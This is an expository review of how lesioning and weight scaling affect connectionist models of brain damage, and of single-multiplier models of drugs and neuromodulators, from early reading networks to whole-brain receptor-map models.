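One result from the same network was much less reliable. After lesions to the connections from the clean-up units back to the feature units, the network got 75 per cent of food words right, but no more than 34 per cent in any other category. In a human patient, this would look like a loss of knowledge about everything except food. But when Hinton and Shallice trained a second copy from different random starting weights, the effect disappeared.

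Small (1991), in *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models*, objected that modellers were choosing types of damage with little regard for neurology. Dyslexia after brain injury usually comes from *focal* damage, such as a stroke, but cutting random connections or adding noise to all the weights causes *diffuse* damage, like that in Alzheimer's disease. Removing units is focal only if the units are neighbours. Small counted uniformly reducing the weights or gain as a legitimate diffuse lesion, comparable to a change in receptor density or neurotransmitter concentration.

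Small compared focal and diffuse damage in a network that identified an object in an image and reported its position, with a separate group of hidden units for each task. Focal damage to either group mainly harmed that group's task. Diffuse damage harmed identification more than location, which matches the order in which these problems usually appear in Alzheimer's disease. The disease may therefore produce this pattern without targeting the brain areas that recognise objects. However, Small pooled the results of deletion, reduction, noise and other methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether uniform reduction and random deletion have the same effect.

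### The average and the spread

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives a simple argument that they should have nearly the same effect in a large network. Leaving aside the bias, a unit's total is a sum of contributions, one for each incoming connection:

$$S = \sum_j c_j, \qquad c_j = w_j a_j$$

If a lesion spares each connection with probability α, a fraction α of the contributions survives, and in a large network their average size stays about the same. The new total is therefore close to α$S$. Multiplying every weight by α gives exactly α$S$, so Bullinaria treats uniform shrinking as a smoothed version of random removal.

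The approximation is good only if the total after a random lesion stays close to its average. If the lesion spares or removes each connection independently, the variance of the total is

$$\operatorname{Var}(S_{\text{lesioned}}) = \alpha(1-\alpha)\sum_j c_j^2$$

When a lesion removes connections at random, each connection's contribution adds to the variance of a unit's total in proportion to its square, so a few large contributions cause much more variation than many small ones with the same sum. For example, if one unit receives 100 contributions of 0.05 and another receives 5 contributions of 1, both have a total of 5. Removing 30 per cent of the connections at random lowers both totals to 3.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.23 for the first unit and 1.02 for the second.

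Bullinaria counts an output as correct if the total is above 2.2, at which a sigmoid unit's activation is 0.9. The unit with 100 contributions fails in fewer than one lesion in a million. The unit with 5 contributions fails whenever it keeps only two or fewer, which happens in about 16 per cent of lesions. Shrinking all the weights by 30 per cent never makes either unit fail. The table gives the percentage of lesions after which each unit still passes:

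| Connections removed | Average total | 100 contributions of 0.05 | 5 contributions of 1 | All weights shrunk by the same percentage instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | over 99.9 | 84 | 100 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 86 | 50 | 100 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 18 | 32 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.5 | under 1 | 16 | 0 |

Uniform shrinking makes both units fail suddenly when α falls below 0.44. Random removal makes them decline gradually instead, and the decline is steeper for the unit with many contributions than for the unit with few. So uniform shrinking understates the harm from mild random damage and overstates it when the damage is severe.

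A unit with many connections can still have a large spread, because positive and negative contributions can cancel in the total but their squares always add. A unit with 30 contributions of 0.5 and 20 of −0.5 also has a total of 5. After a random loss of 30 per cent of its connections, the total has a standard deviation of 1.62, and the unit fails about a fifth of the time.

In networks he had trained, Bullinaria measured the ratio of each individual contribution to the unit's total. Very few contributions were larger than the total in a network with 100 hidden units. Many were much larger in a network with 30 hidden units doing the same task, so removing a single connection could change the answer. He concluded that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before random lesions have stable effects. If such a large network is impractical, he recommends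 shrinking all the weights to estimate what random lesions would do to a larger one. He adds that this replaces focal damage with diffuse damage, so the modeller should keep in mind what the shrinking represents.

The argument also covers only one step of the computation. A sigmoid unit passes its total input through a curve, so the average of several outputs usually differs from the output for the average total. For example, if two lesions leave totals of 1 and 6, the outputs are 0.73 and nearly 1, which average 0.86. The average total is 3.5, which gives an output of 0.97. In a network with several layers, these differences affect the input to the next layer.

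### Dissociations in a network that is too small

Bullinaria and Chater showed that results from a small network can be misleading. They trained a network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs on all 256 possible patterns of eight zeros and ones. The network had to copy 224 of the patterns unchanged. For the other 32, whose first four digits were all ones or all zeros, it had to flip the last three digits. They presented these exceptions twice as often as the other patterns. The hidden layer had twice as many units as the task required.

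Bullinaria and Chater then damaged the network in many ways and reported the strongest dissociations they found:

| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| All weights shrunk by one factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Each weight rescaled at random | 37.1% | 100.0% |
| Noise added to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| A different hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
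| One connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| A different connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Cutting one connection ruined half of the exceptions and left the rule nearly intact, while cutting another ruined much of the rule and none of the exceptions. The network had only one hidden layer for both. The critical units and connections happened to have large effects on the output, but Bullinaria and Chater could not identify any job that they did by themselves. A neuropsychologist who saw these patterns in two patients might still infer separate mechanisms for rules and exceptions.

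Uniform shrinking produced no such reversal. It destroyed almost all the exceptions before it caused a single error on the rule. Bullinaria reports that in larger networks random damage no longer caused losses of the rule alone, and it too harmed the exceptions more. Bullinaria and Chater's longer 1995 study compared uniform shrinking with random removal of units, random removal of connections, noise, and subtracting a constant from every weight. Guest and colleagues summarise that study as finding that the differences between types of damage came from chance, and that in larger networks shrinking was the least noisy approximation to the others.

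### Learned first, lost last

The exceptions are more fragile because of the way a network learns. Bullinaria took a partly trained reading network, gave it extra training on one word at a time, and measured its error on the word "tint". Extra training on "dint" reduced the error, because both words need the same changes for the letters "int". Extra training on "pint" increased it, because "pint" has a long vowel. Extra training on "comb" had almost no effect. Training on regular words therefore improves performance on other regular words, while training on exceptions worsens it. The network also learns frequent words faster, because training adjusts the weights for them more often.

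Bullinaria trained a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs on regular and irregular patterns. Half of each kind appeared 20 times as often as the rest. The totals for the regular and frequent items passed the threshold of 2.2 sooner than those for the irregular and rare items, and were further beyond it by the end of training. He then removed more and more connections at random, and the totals shrank back towards zero. The items nearest the threshold crossed back over it first, so the network lost items in roughly the reverse of the order in which it had learned them.

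With uniform shrinking, the items with the smallest totals fail first. If shrinking the weights multiplies an item's total by α, the item fails when α falls below the threshold of 2.2 divided by its original total. An item with a total of 4 fails below α = 0.55, and an item with a total of 10 fails below α = 0.22. Adding noise to the weights moves the totals up or down at random instead of shrinking them, but items that start close to the threshold are still the most likely to cross it.

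Bullinaria used the same principle to explain some cases of *surface dyslexia*, which makes irregular words hard to read. The patient KT read every regular word on a test correctly but only 47 per cent of the irregular ones. Patients like KT typically pronounce irregular words as if they were regular. Damaged reading networks make the same errors, because when the total for an irregular pronunciation drifts, the nearest alternative is usually the regular one.

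The rule gives the wrong prediction if a modeller considers regularity but ignores frequency. In 1993 Virginia Marchman trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs and found that damage hurt the regular verbs more than the irregular ones. This appeared to contradict Bullinaria and Chater. But Marchman had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones, since the most common English verbs are often irregular. Bullinaria reproduced her result in his own network with a frequency ratio of 20. The network learned the common irregular items before the rare regular ones and kept them longer under damage. He argues that Marchman mistook an effect of frequency for an effect of regularity.

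He then trained networks on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, varying the relative frequency of the two kinds over five orders of magnitude. By choosing the ratio, he could produce a strong dissociation in either direction. A modeller's choice of training frequencies can therefore unintentionally determine which ability the damaged network seems to lose selectively.

### When damage curves cross

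In some of Bullinaria's networks, the direction of the dissociation depended on how severe the damage was. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones, so the two performance curves crossed as severity increased.

The same thing happens with the two units in the earlier table of lesions if each supports a different task. When 30 per cent of the connections are lost, the task that depends on 100 small contributions is nearly perfect, and the other succeeds 84 per cent of the time. When 70 per cent are lost, the task with 100 contributions almost always fails, but the other succeeds 16 per cent of the time. A patient with mild damage and a patient with severe damage would therefore show opposite patterns, even though both had the same kind of damage to the same resource.

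Neuropsychologists call this a *resource artefact*. Its sign is that the patient with mild damage does better than the patient with severe damage on both tasks. In the example, the mild patient scores nearly 100 and 84 per cent, and the severe patient scores under 1 and 16 per cent. If more damage always lowers performance, differences in the severity of one kind of damage can't make each patient better than the other at one of the tasks. Shallice therefore accepted a reversal within patients as evidence for separate mechanisms only if each patient also outperformed the other on one of the tasks.

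Bullinaria found that even this stronger pattern can arise without separate mechanisms, though only under special conditions. He removed hidden units from one copy of a network and connections from another. Performance on the frequent irregular items and the rare regular items declined at different rates under the two kinds of damage. With a frequency ratio near 30 and the right amount of each kind of damage, each network did better than the other on one kind of item. He doubted at first that such a delicate balance would occur in nature, but noted that it may occur in language, because irregular words tend to drop out or become regular unless people use them often, which leaves mostly common ones.

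### Animals and artefacts under four kinds of damage

Bullinaria's results suggest that the kind of damage matters little in a large network, apart from the noise that random lesions add. Guest and colleagues tested this directly in the study that questioned the matching of cut connections to white matter and noise to grey matter. They started with a network that Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used to explain two diseases. Semantic dementia erodes knowledge of living things and objects about equally, while herpes encephalitis often affects knowledge of living things more. Lambon Ralph and colleagues had reproduced the even loss by cutting random connections, which they thought made the network's attractors dimmer, and the uneven loss by adding noise to the weights, which they thought distorted the attractors.

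The network had 64 units for visual features, 112 for verbal descriptions and 40 for names, all connected in both directions to a central group of "hub" units. It learned 48 items in six categories: birds, mammals, fruits, tools, vehicles and household objects. In a naming test, Guest and colleagues held the visual units at an item's features for two update cycles, then released them for five more. The most active name unit counted as the answer if its activation was above 0.5.

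They used two sets of training items. One came with the publicly available software for the model. They generated the other from a published template, which gave the probability of each feature for each category. For each set, they trained 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They then damaged every network ten times at each severity, in four ways:

- They cut between 2.5 and 50 per cent of the connections at random.
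- They added random noise to every weight, at first between −0.05 and 0.05 and finally between −1 and 1.
- They removed hub units at random, with a probability that rose from 0 to 1.
- They multiplied all the weights by a factor between 0.75 and 0.55.

Performance stayed near perfect at factors above 0.75 and fell to the floor at factors below 0.55. This range was probably so narrow partly because the biases stayed at −2 throughout. A unit with a weighted input of 3 and a bias of −2 has a total input of 1 and an activation of 0.73. At α = 0.65, the weighted input falls to 1.95 and the activation to 0.49, just under the threshold for naming.

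Guest and colleagues plotted naming accuracy against severity, with separate curves for animals and artefacts, and measured the area between the curves. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for that area. Positive numbers mean the damaged networks named artefacts better than animals, and negative numbers mean the reverse.

| Damage | Trained on the software's items | Trained on the template's items |
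|---|---|---|
| Connections cut | −0.001 to +0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Noise added to weights | +0.068 to +0.079 | +0.014 to +0.026 |
| Hub units removed | +0.001 to +0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| All weights shrunk | +0.007 to +0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

Shrinking the weights harmed animal naming more than artefact naming after training on the software's items, but harmed artefact naming more after training on the template's items. Removing hub units had the same effects. Noise was the only kind of damage that harmed animal naming more after both kinds of training. Each kind of damage has its own scale of severity, so the signs of the areas are easier to compare across rows than their sizes.

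Random lesions can't explain the reversal, because shrinking the weights isn't random and the result held across 20 networks. The amount of training doesn't explain it either, because Guest and colleagues got similar results for the template's items when they trained for four times as long and when they halved or doubled the learning rate. The confidence intervals make the reversal for shrinking look stronger than it is, because they come from different networks trained on one set of template items. When Guest and colleagues generated 20 sets from the template and trained one network on each, the average area for shrinking was −0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The average for cutting connections was −0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.006, so the advantage for animals was more consistent after cutting than after shrinking.

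Animals had about 42 features in the software's training items but 36 in the template's, while artefacts had roughly 25 in both. In further simulations, Guest and colleagues gave the template's animals about as many features as the software's, and the networks then behaved like those trained on the software's items. Animals also resemble one another more than artefacts do, which makes them easier to confuse. They found that an item's number of features and its similarity to other items had opposite effects on its resistance to cut connections. The even loss that looked like semantic dementia depended on a balance between these two effects.

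Guest and colleagues also objected to describing cut connections as "dimming". Between 43 and 54 per cent of the weights in each part of the network were positive, so random cuts removed inhibition about as often as excitation. They thought uniform shrinking was a more natural way to make attractors shallow, yet it did not reproduce the even loss that dimming was supposed to cause. Their point about the signs is less decisive than it seems, because uniform shrinking also weakens inhibition. By Bullinaria's argument, random cutting moves the total input to each unit towards zero by the same average proportion as shrinking, whatever the mix of signs. A balanced mix matters because it makes these totals more spread out.

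### Making coffee and tea

For their second test, Guest and colleagues used a network that Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut had built to model everyday routines. At each step, the network's input described the object in view and the object in hand, and its output was an action such as "pick up" or "fixate spoon". A group of *context units* held a copy of the hidden units' activations from the previous step, which let the network keep track of its place in the routine. The network had learned four ways of making coffee, each with 37 steps, and two ways of making tea, each with 20.

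Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the context units to model patients who lose track of familiar tasks. Guest and colleagues compared this noise with four other kinds of damage. They trained 12 copies of the network and ran each copy 500 times on each drink. For the other kinds of damage, they added noise to the weights from the context units to the hidden units, cut 5 per cent of those connections, removed 5 per cent of the context units, and multiplied all the network's weights by the same factor.

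All five kinds of damage tended to cause errors at the boundaries between subtasks, for example after the network had added sugar and should have moved on to the cream. The four kinds other than shrinking also produced the same mixture of errors. Under mild or moderate damage, the network often left out a whole subtask when making coffee and often inserted an extra one when making tea. Under severe damage, it made more errors within subtasks. Guest and colleagues attribute the difference between coffee and tea to the similarity of the two routines. The network can slip from making coffee into making tea, which leaves out the cream, or from tea into coffee, which adds it.

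Shrinking the weights had no effect until the factor fell below 0.88 for coffee and 0.49 for tea. Below these thresholds, the network left out subtasks in both routines, but it never inserted an extra subtask or performed actions in the wrong order. At factors below about 0.2, every unit had an activation of about 0.5 whatever the input, and the network no longer did anything meaningful.

Shrinking has no random element, so sharp thresholds are expected, as with the two units that both failed at α = 0.44. The lack of randomness may also explain the missing intrusions. Random damage pushes the context units in a different direction each time, so it can sometimes push the network from one routine into the other. Shrinking changes the context in the same way on every run, perhaps never in the direction that leads from tea to coffee.

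The comparison also changed the location of the damage, however. Guest and colleagues applied the other four kinds of damage only to the context units or their connections, but shrank the weights throughout the network, including those that carry information about the objects in view. The difference in errors could come from the wider reach of the shrinking, its lack of randomness, or both. Shrinking only the weights from the context units would separate these explanations.

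## A single multiplier on the weights as a model of a drug

Modellers of brain damage shrank all of a network's weights by the same factor, as a less noisy substitute for random lesions. Other modellers have used a single multiplier on the weights to represent a drug or one of the brain's own neuromodulators. They treat it as something like a dose and plot how the network's behaviour changes as the multiplier rises.

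### The dose-response equation

Pharmacologists usually describe a dose-response curve with the Hill equation:

$$E = E_{\max}\,\frac{D^{\,n}}{D^{\,n} + \mathrm{EC}_{50}^{\,n}}$$

$D$ is the dose, $E$ is the effect and $E_{\max}$ is the largest effect the drug can produce. When $D$ equals the EC50, the effect is half of $E_{\max}$. The exponent $n$, called the *Hill slope*, sets how steeply the effect rises with dose. At $n = 1$, a tenth of the EC50 gives 9 per cent of the maximal effect and ten times the EC50 gives 91 per cent. Raising the effect from 10 to 90 per cent of the maximum takes an 81-fold increase in dose at $n = 1$ and a threefold increase at $n = 4$.

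The case $n = 1$ has a simple physical basis. If drug molecules keep attaching to receptors and coming off, the share of receptors they occupy settles at $D/(D+K)$, where $K$ is the concentration that fills half of them. A lower $K$ means a higher *affinity*, or tighter binding. The EC50 can be well below $K$, because some cells respond fully when only a few of their receptors are occupied.

A multiplier on the weights differs from a dose in two ways. A multiplier of 1 leaves the network unchanged, as a dose of 0 does a patient. Also, more of a drug has no further effect once its receptors are full, but an experimenter can raise a multiplier without limit. The multiplier therefore corresponds more closely to the drug's effect on a synapse than to the amount of drug in the body.

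### Dopamine as a change of gain

*Catecholamines* are a family of neuromodulators that includes dopamine and noradrenaline. They make neurons respond more strongly to both excitatory and inhibitory input. Servan-Schreiber, Printz and Cohen (1990), in *A Network Model of Catecholamine Effects*, represented this as a change in the gain $G$ of a sigmoid unit:

$$f_G(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Gx+B)}}$$

Here $x$ is the unit's total input and $B$ is a fixed bias. Because $G$ multiplies the input but not the bias, raising $G$ has the same effect as multiplying all the unit's incoming weights by the same factor and leaving the bias unchanged.

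Their main result is that higher gain does not help a single unit detect a signal, but can help a network of such units. Suppose a unit receives noisy input that sometimes contains a faint signal, and an observer reads any output above a cut-off as "signal". A higher input always gives a higher output, whatever the gain, so every cut-off on the output corresponds to a cut-off on the input. If the gain changes, the observer can move the cut-off to match and keep the same best possible balance between hits and false alarms.

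In a chain of two units, noise can also enter between them, and gain then matters because the first unit amplifies the signal before the noise is added. Suppose the first unit's input is 1 when the signal is present and −1 when it is absent, and its bias is zero. At a gain of 1 its outputs are 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46. At a gain of 2 they are 0.88 and 0.12, a gap of 0.76. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to the output before it reaches the second unit, the best cut-off gives the right answer 68 per cent of the time at the lower gain and 78 per cent at the higher one.

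The benefit depends on where the inputs fall on the curve. If they are 4 and 2 instead of 1 and −1, both lie on the flat upper part, and doubling the gain shrinks the gap between the outputs from 0.10 to 0.02.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used their result to explain how stimulants affect people's performance on signal-detection tasks. Keeler, Pichler and Ross gave noradrenaline a similar role in a model from about the same time. Their network became disorganised once noise passed a threshold, and they proposed that noradrenaline adjusts the signal-to-noise ratio.

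*Context, Cortex, and Dopamine* (Cohen and Servan-Schreiber, 1992) applied the idea to schizophrenia, using networks built for three tasks that people with schizophrenia find difficult. In the Stroop task, a person names the ink colour of a word, such as RED printed in green. In the continuous performance test, a person watches a series of stimuli for a target. In the third task, a person uses context to choose the right meaning of an ambiguous word. Each network had units that held the context, such as the instruction to name the colour. These units stood for the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe. Reducing their gain reproduced the patients' pattern of performance in all three tasks.

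Invented numbers can show how this could work in the Stroop task. Reading is a stronger habit than naming colours, so suppose the word gives 1.5 units of support to "red" and the ink gives 0.75 to "green". A context unit with a total input of 2 and no bias adds its activation of 0.88 to "green", which wins by 1.63 to 1.5. Halving the gain lowers the context unit's activation to 0.73, and "red" wins by 1.5 to 1.48. The patient's colour naming would seem damaged, although the colour pathway is intact.

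### One network with two opposite behaviours

Cohen and Servan-Schreiber changed the gain of networks that had already learned their tasks. Tsuda and colleagues instead included the multiplier in training, to find out whether it could switch one network between opposite behaviours. Their networks had 200 sigmoid units, of which 160 only excited other units and 40 only inhibited them. In each simulated one-second trial, the input either contained a pulse or did not. The correct output depended on whether the "neuromodulator" was present:

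| | Pulse | No pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | +1 | 0 |
| Weights multiplied | 0 | −1 |

Tsuda and colleagues trained the same underlying weights on both kinds of trial, but multiplied the connections between the units by a fixed factor on the trials in the second row. The network received no other cue about which row applied. Without this change in the weights, no network could satisfy both rows, because it would have to give different outputs for identical inputs.

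Scaling can switch behaviour in this way because it magnifies the difference between a unit's excitation and inhibition while leaving their ratio unchanged. Suppose a unit receives excitation of 6 and inhibition of 5. Its total input is 1 and its activation is 0.73. Multiplying the weights by 9 raises the total to 9 and the activation to almost 1. If the unit instead receives excitation of 5 and inhibition of 6, the same scaling lowers its activation from 0.27 to almost 0. These changes then spread through the loops in the network. The network can be trained so that its activity patterns with and without scaling produce different outputs.

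The networks learned the task perfectly with every amplifying factor that Tsuda and colleagues tried, but some shrinking factors failed. Dividing the weights by 1.11 left the two conditions too similar to tell apart, and dividing them by 100 almost silenced the connections.

The multiplier also worked when it applied to only a tenth of the units, or only to the excitatory or the inhibitory ones. When each behaviour had its own tenth of the units, eight out of ten networks learned nine behaviours. When Tsuda and colleagues applied different multipliers to the whole network, all five networks learned three behaviours but none learned four. Targeting different groups of units therefore let a drug-like signal control many more behaviours than varying its strength alone.

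### Different sensitivities in equally good networks

Tsuda and colleagues then trained 29 networks with a factor of 9 and tested them at nine levels from 1 to 9. For trials with a pulse, the output halfway through the trial fell from +1 to 0 as the multiplier $f$ rose. They fitted a sigmoid to each network's outputs:

$$\text{output} = 1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{af+b}}$$

The output is one half when $af + b = 0$, so the network's EC50 is $-b/a$. The number $a$ sets the steepness of the curve, but it isn't a Hill slope, because this curve is a sigmoid in the multiplier itself, whereas the Hill equation gives a sigmoid in the logarithm of the dose.

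All 29 networks did the trained task equally well, but their EC50s ranged from 2.1 to 6.5 and the steepness of their curves from 0.9 to 26.3. At a steepness of 0.9, the multiplier must change by 4.9 to take the output from 90 to 10 per cent of its range, while at 26.3 a change of 0.17 is enough. This change is much smaller than the gap between neighbouring test levels, so the steepest values are only rough estimates.

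The threefold range in EC50 could correspond to a much wider range of drug doses. Suppose a drug raises the multiplier from 1 towards a ceiling of 9 in proportion to the receptors it occupies. The most sensitive network then reaches its EC50 when 14 per cent of the receptors are occupied, and the least sensitive when 69 per cent are. By the occupancy formula, the least sensitive network needs about 14 times the dose. Tsuda and colleagues did not model the link between dose and multiplier, and a different link would give a different figure.

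The networks varied in sensitivity because training fixed their behaviour only at multipliers of 1 and 9. Tsuda and colleagues compared each network's activity at intermediate multipliers with a straight line between its activity at 1 and at 9. Points halfway along the line gave nearly the same output in every network. But the actual activity followed a curved path as the multiplier changed, and networks whose path set off at a wider angle from the line had higher EC50s (a correlation of 0.60). So did networks with a longer tail of strong excitatory weights (a correlation of 0.51). Separately, these measures account for about 36 and 26 per cent of the variation in EC50, so neither would predict an individual network's sensitivity well.

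Tsuda and colleagues call this variation "circuit-based sensitivity" and suggest that it helps explain why patients respond so differently to the same psychiatric drug. Their simulation shows that sensitivity can differ without any difference in receptors or in how fast the body clears the drug. Experiments on people would be needed to find out how much of the variation between patients comes from this source. A retitled version of the work, which uses the term "hyperchannels" instead of "hypertubes" of activity, keeps the finding about individual sensitivity.

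Multipliers above 9 served as a model of an overdose. In some networks the activity moved into a new region and the output became wrong, while in others the output did not change. For the networks whose output became wrong, the best fit was a double sigmoid, with one curve for the trained change in behaviour and another for the overdose.

The training limits what these results can show about other networks. An ordinary model is trained only with its weights at full strength, so training doesn't optimise its behaviour at a multiplier of 0.7. Tsuda and colleagues showed that weights exist for which a multiplier acts as a clean switch, but scaling a ready-made network may not uncover a second organised behaviour. The overdose tests come closest to scaling an ordinary model, and their results varied from network to network.

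An animal's circuits develop in the presence of its own dopamine, just as these networks were trained with the multiplier. A synthetic drug can affect receptors in a pattern that the brain's own chemicals never produce, which is more like scaling the weights of a network trained without a multiplier.

### Hungry flies and electric current

Tsuda and colleagues compared their model with a 2012 experiment on fruit flies by Inagaki and colleagues. A fly extends its mouthpart, the proboscis, when it tastes sugar. Hungry flies respond to weaker sugar solutions, and so do flies that have eaten L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine. Tsuda and colleagues trained networks to match the responses of fed flies when the multiplier was 1 and of flies starved for two days when it was 5. The multiplier acted on a fifth of the units.

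At a multiplier of 3, which the networks had not been trained on, their average response closely matched that of flies starved for one day and of flies that had eaten an intermediate dose of L-dopa. This match is limited support for the model, because any network that changes smoothly would be expected to give an intermediate curve at an intermediate multiplier, and the modellers chose the scale from 1 to 5. Individual networks also differed widely, with the probability of a response at one sugar concentration ranging from 0.10 to 0.66 across 30 networks. Comparing that spread with the spread among individual flies would be a stricter test.

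They also compared the multiplier with an electric current, as a model of *deep brain stimulation*, in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to a small area of the brain. The multiplier scales the target units' output signals, while the current adds a constant to their input. Applying current to a random group of units did not impair performance. Applying it to the units that the multiplier normally affected pushed the network towards its other behaviour.

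As with the multiplier, networks varied in their sensitivity to inhibitory current. Some reached half of the full change in output at 2.6 units, while others had not reached it at the maximum of 9. A network's sensitivity to current did not correlate significantly with its sensitivity to the multiplier (p = 0.61). Tsuda and colleagues suggest that this may help to explain why some patients who do not respond to drugs respond to deep brain stimulation. With 30 networks, however, only a correlation of about 0.36 or more would be significant, so the test could have missed a weak link. When they measured the output at maximum current instead, the p-value was 0.10.

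### Gain that changes during a task

*Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* (Kim, Larsen and Parkes, 2023) reviews work on how neuromodulation reconfigures recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. In one study, Wainstein and colleagues trained a network to classify an ambiguous input that gradually changed from one category to another, then changed the network's gain. At higher gain, the network switched to the new category earlier. They linked this to people watching an ambiguous picture, whose pupils tended to widen around the moment they began to see a different object. Wide pupils are an indirect sign that the brain is releasing neuromodulators such as noradrenaline.

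Changing the strength of recurrent connections has large effects partly because the change applies again at every time step. Consider a unit that feeds back into itself with a weight of 0.97. After 30 steps, 40 per cent of a brief input remains. Multiplying the weight by 0.93 leaves only 5 per cent. Multiplying it by 1.05 makes the input grow to 173 per cent of its original size, so old inputs eventually outweigh new ones.

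The dose-response curve can have a peak. Kim and colleagues describe a network of 50 units that must recall a pulse from 30 steps earlier. Without connections between the units, it cannot recall anything. Recall improves as the connections become stronger, then worsens once the network retains traces of more past inputs than its 50 units can keep apart. The Hill equation describes an effect that only rises, so it can't fit a curve with a peak.

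In the model of Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, the multipliers vary over time and the network learns to control them. A small, slow network sends several signals to a larger one. The larger network's weight matrix is a sum of $K$ simple pieces, and each signal $s_k$, always between 0 and 1, scales one of them:

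$$W(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(t)\,\ell_k r_k^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one pattern of activity, $r_k$, and produces another, $\ell_k$. In a simplified version without the units' curved response, the activity along piece $k$ decays at a rate of $(1-s_k)/\tau$, where $s_k$ is the signal for that piece and $\tau$ is a time constant. A signal near 1 therefore preserves a memory, while one near 0 erases it. With $\tau = 10$, 37 per cent of the activity remains after ten time units if the signal is 0, and 90 per cent if it is 0.9.

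Costacurta and colleagues trained the model to measure the time between two cues and then produce a ramp of the same length. Ten copies had lower error than ten ordinary networks with about the same number of weights, on the four trained intervals and on longer and shorter ones. When the researchers held one of the three signals near its starting value, the model could no longer adjust the slope of the ramp.

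In another experiment, they trained the whole model on three tasks, then froze the larger network and trained only the smaller one on a fourth. The model learned the fourth task more consistently than an ordinary network with retrained input weights. Like Tsuda and colleagues, they trained the weights together with the signals that scale them.

Vedovati and Ching (2024), in *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics*, compared changing units' excitability with changing the strength of the connections between them. They concluded that the two mechanisms complement each other when one network has to learn many tasks.

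### Whole-brain models with receptor maps

A drug reaches the whole brain, but receptors are denser in some regions than in others. Some modellers therefore calculate a separate gain for each region. The first models of this kind simulated LSD with a map of one serotonin receptor, 5-HT2A. In *Multi-receptor whole-brain modeling reveals affinity-driven chemoarchitectural mechanism of virtual atomoxetine action*, Monge-Asensio, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) used maps of 14 receptors to simulate atomoxetine, which blocks the reabsorption of noradrenaline and raises catecholamine levels throughout the brain.

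They scanned 24 healthy people twice, once after 40 milligrams of atomoxetine and once after a placebo. Their model divides the cortex into 62 regions, each with an excitatory and an inhibitory population, and connects the regions according to a map of fibre tracts. The gain of region $i$ is

$$M_i = 1 + w_{\text{bias}} + \sum_{r=1}^{15} w_r R_{i,r}$$

$R_{i,r}$ is the level of receptor $r$ in region $i$, estimated from gene activity. The fifteenth map gives the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory receptors. The weight $w_r$ is between −1 and 1 and sets how strongly and in which direction receptor $r$ affects the gain. It is the same in every region. A gain of 1 means no modulation.

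With two receptors and no bias, one drug can have opposite effects in two regions. If the receptors' weights are 0.5 and −0.3, a region with receptor levels of 0.8 and 0.2 has a gain of 1.34, while a region with levels of 0.3 and 0.6 has a gain of 0.97.

Monge-Asensio and colleagues fitted the weights so that simulated activity matched the scans, and repeated the fit 50 times for each condition. No single receptor's weight differed reliably between drug and placebo. The overall pattern of weights, however, came to resemble the receptors' binding affinities. They then replaced the 14 separate changes with a single number $c$:

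$$w_r^{\text{drug}} = w_r^{\text{placebo}} + c\,z_r$$

Here $z_r$ is the affinity of receptor $r$, expressed as its distance from the average. A negative $c$ made the simulated placebo state resemble the drug state. The model again represents the drug's effect with a single number, but this number acts through 14 maps and so changes each region differently.

The maps measure gene activity, which is an imperfect guide to the number of working receptors. The 50 repetitions show that the fitting procedure is stable, but the evidence about people comes from only 24 participants.

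### Excitation, inhibition and time

Even these regional models use one gain for both the excitatory and inhibitory cells in a region, but many drugs act on only excitation or only inhibition. Sedatives such as diazepam, for example, strengthen the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter.

The difference matters most when excitation and inhibition nearly cancel. Take the unit with 6 units of excitation and 5 of inhibition, and reduce one or both by 20 per cent:

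| Change | Excitation | Inhibition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Both reduced | 4.8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Only inhibition reduced | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Only excitation reduced | 4.8 | 5 | −0.2 |

Shrinking all the weights equally lowers the total by a fifth. A drug that weakens only inhibition doubles it, and a drug that weakens only excitation reverses its sign. Scaling all the weights by one factor is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive a circuit would be to a selective drug.

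A drug's concentration also changes over time. If the peak concentration is ten times the EC50 and the body removes half of the remaining drug every few hours, the effect stays above half of its maximum for about 3.3 half-lives, until the concentration has fallen tenfold. Experimenters who multiply a network's weights usually keep the same factor throughout the test, but they could easily change it from one word to the next to test how the network behaves as the "drug" wears off.

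The brain also responds to a drug by changing its own receptors, so the same dose can have a different effect after a month. A network with fixed weights has no such response unless someone builds one in. *Learned adaptive properties for mitigation of weight perturbations in embedded spiking networks* describes one way to do this in networks whose units communicate in brief pulses. A single signal, sent to the whole network, adjusted each unit's threshold or time constant, and training determined how each unit responded to it. The signal restored accuracy after a wide range of changes to the weights, but only in recurrent networks, which have feedback connections.

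### Receptor types in a transformer

Cells or synapses that share a receptor type respond to the same chemical, and they are often scattered across many regions. A transformer has no chemicals, so a researcher who wants to imitate a selective drug must choose which weights to treat as having the receptor.

The simplest way to choose which weights to scale is by kind of matrix. Every layer has its own query, key, value and output matrices, just as many brain regions have the same receptor. Shrinking the query and key matrices usually flattens a head's attention, while shrinking the value and output matrices only weakens its contribution. But every head has all four kinds, so no head corresponds to a cell that lacks the receptor.

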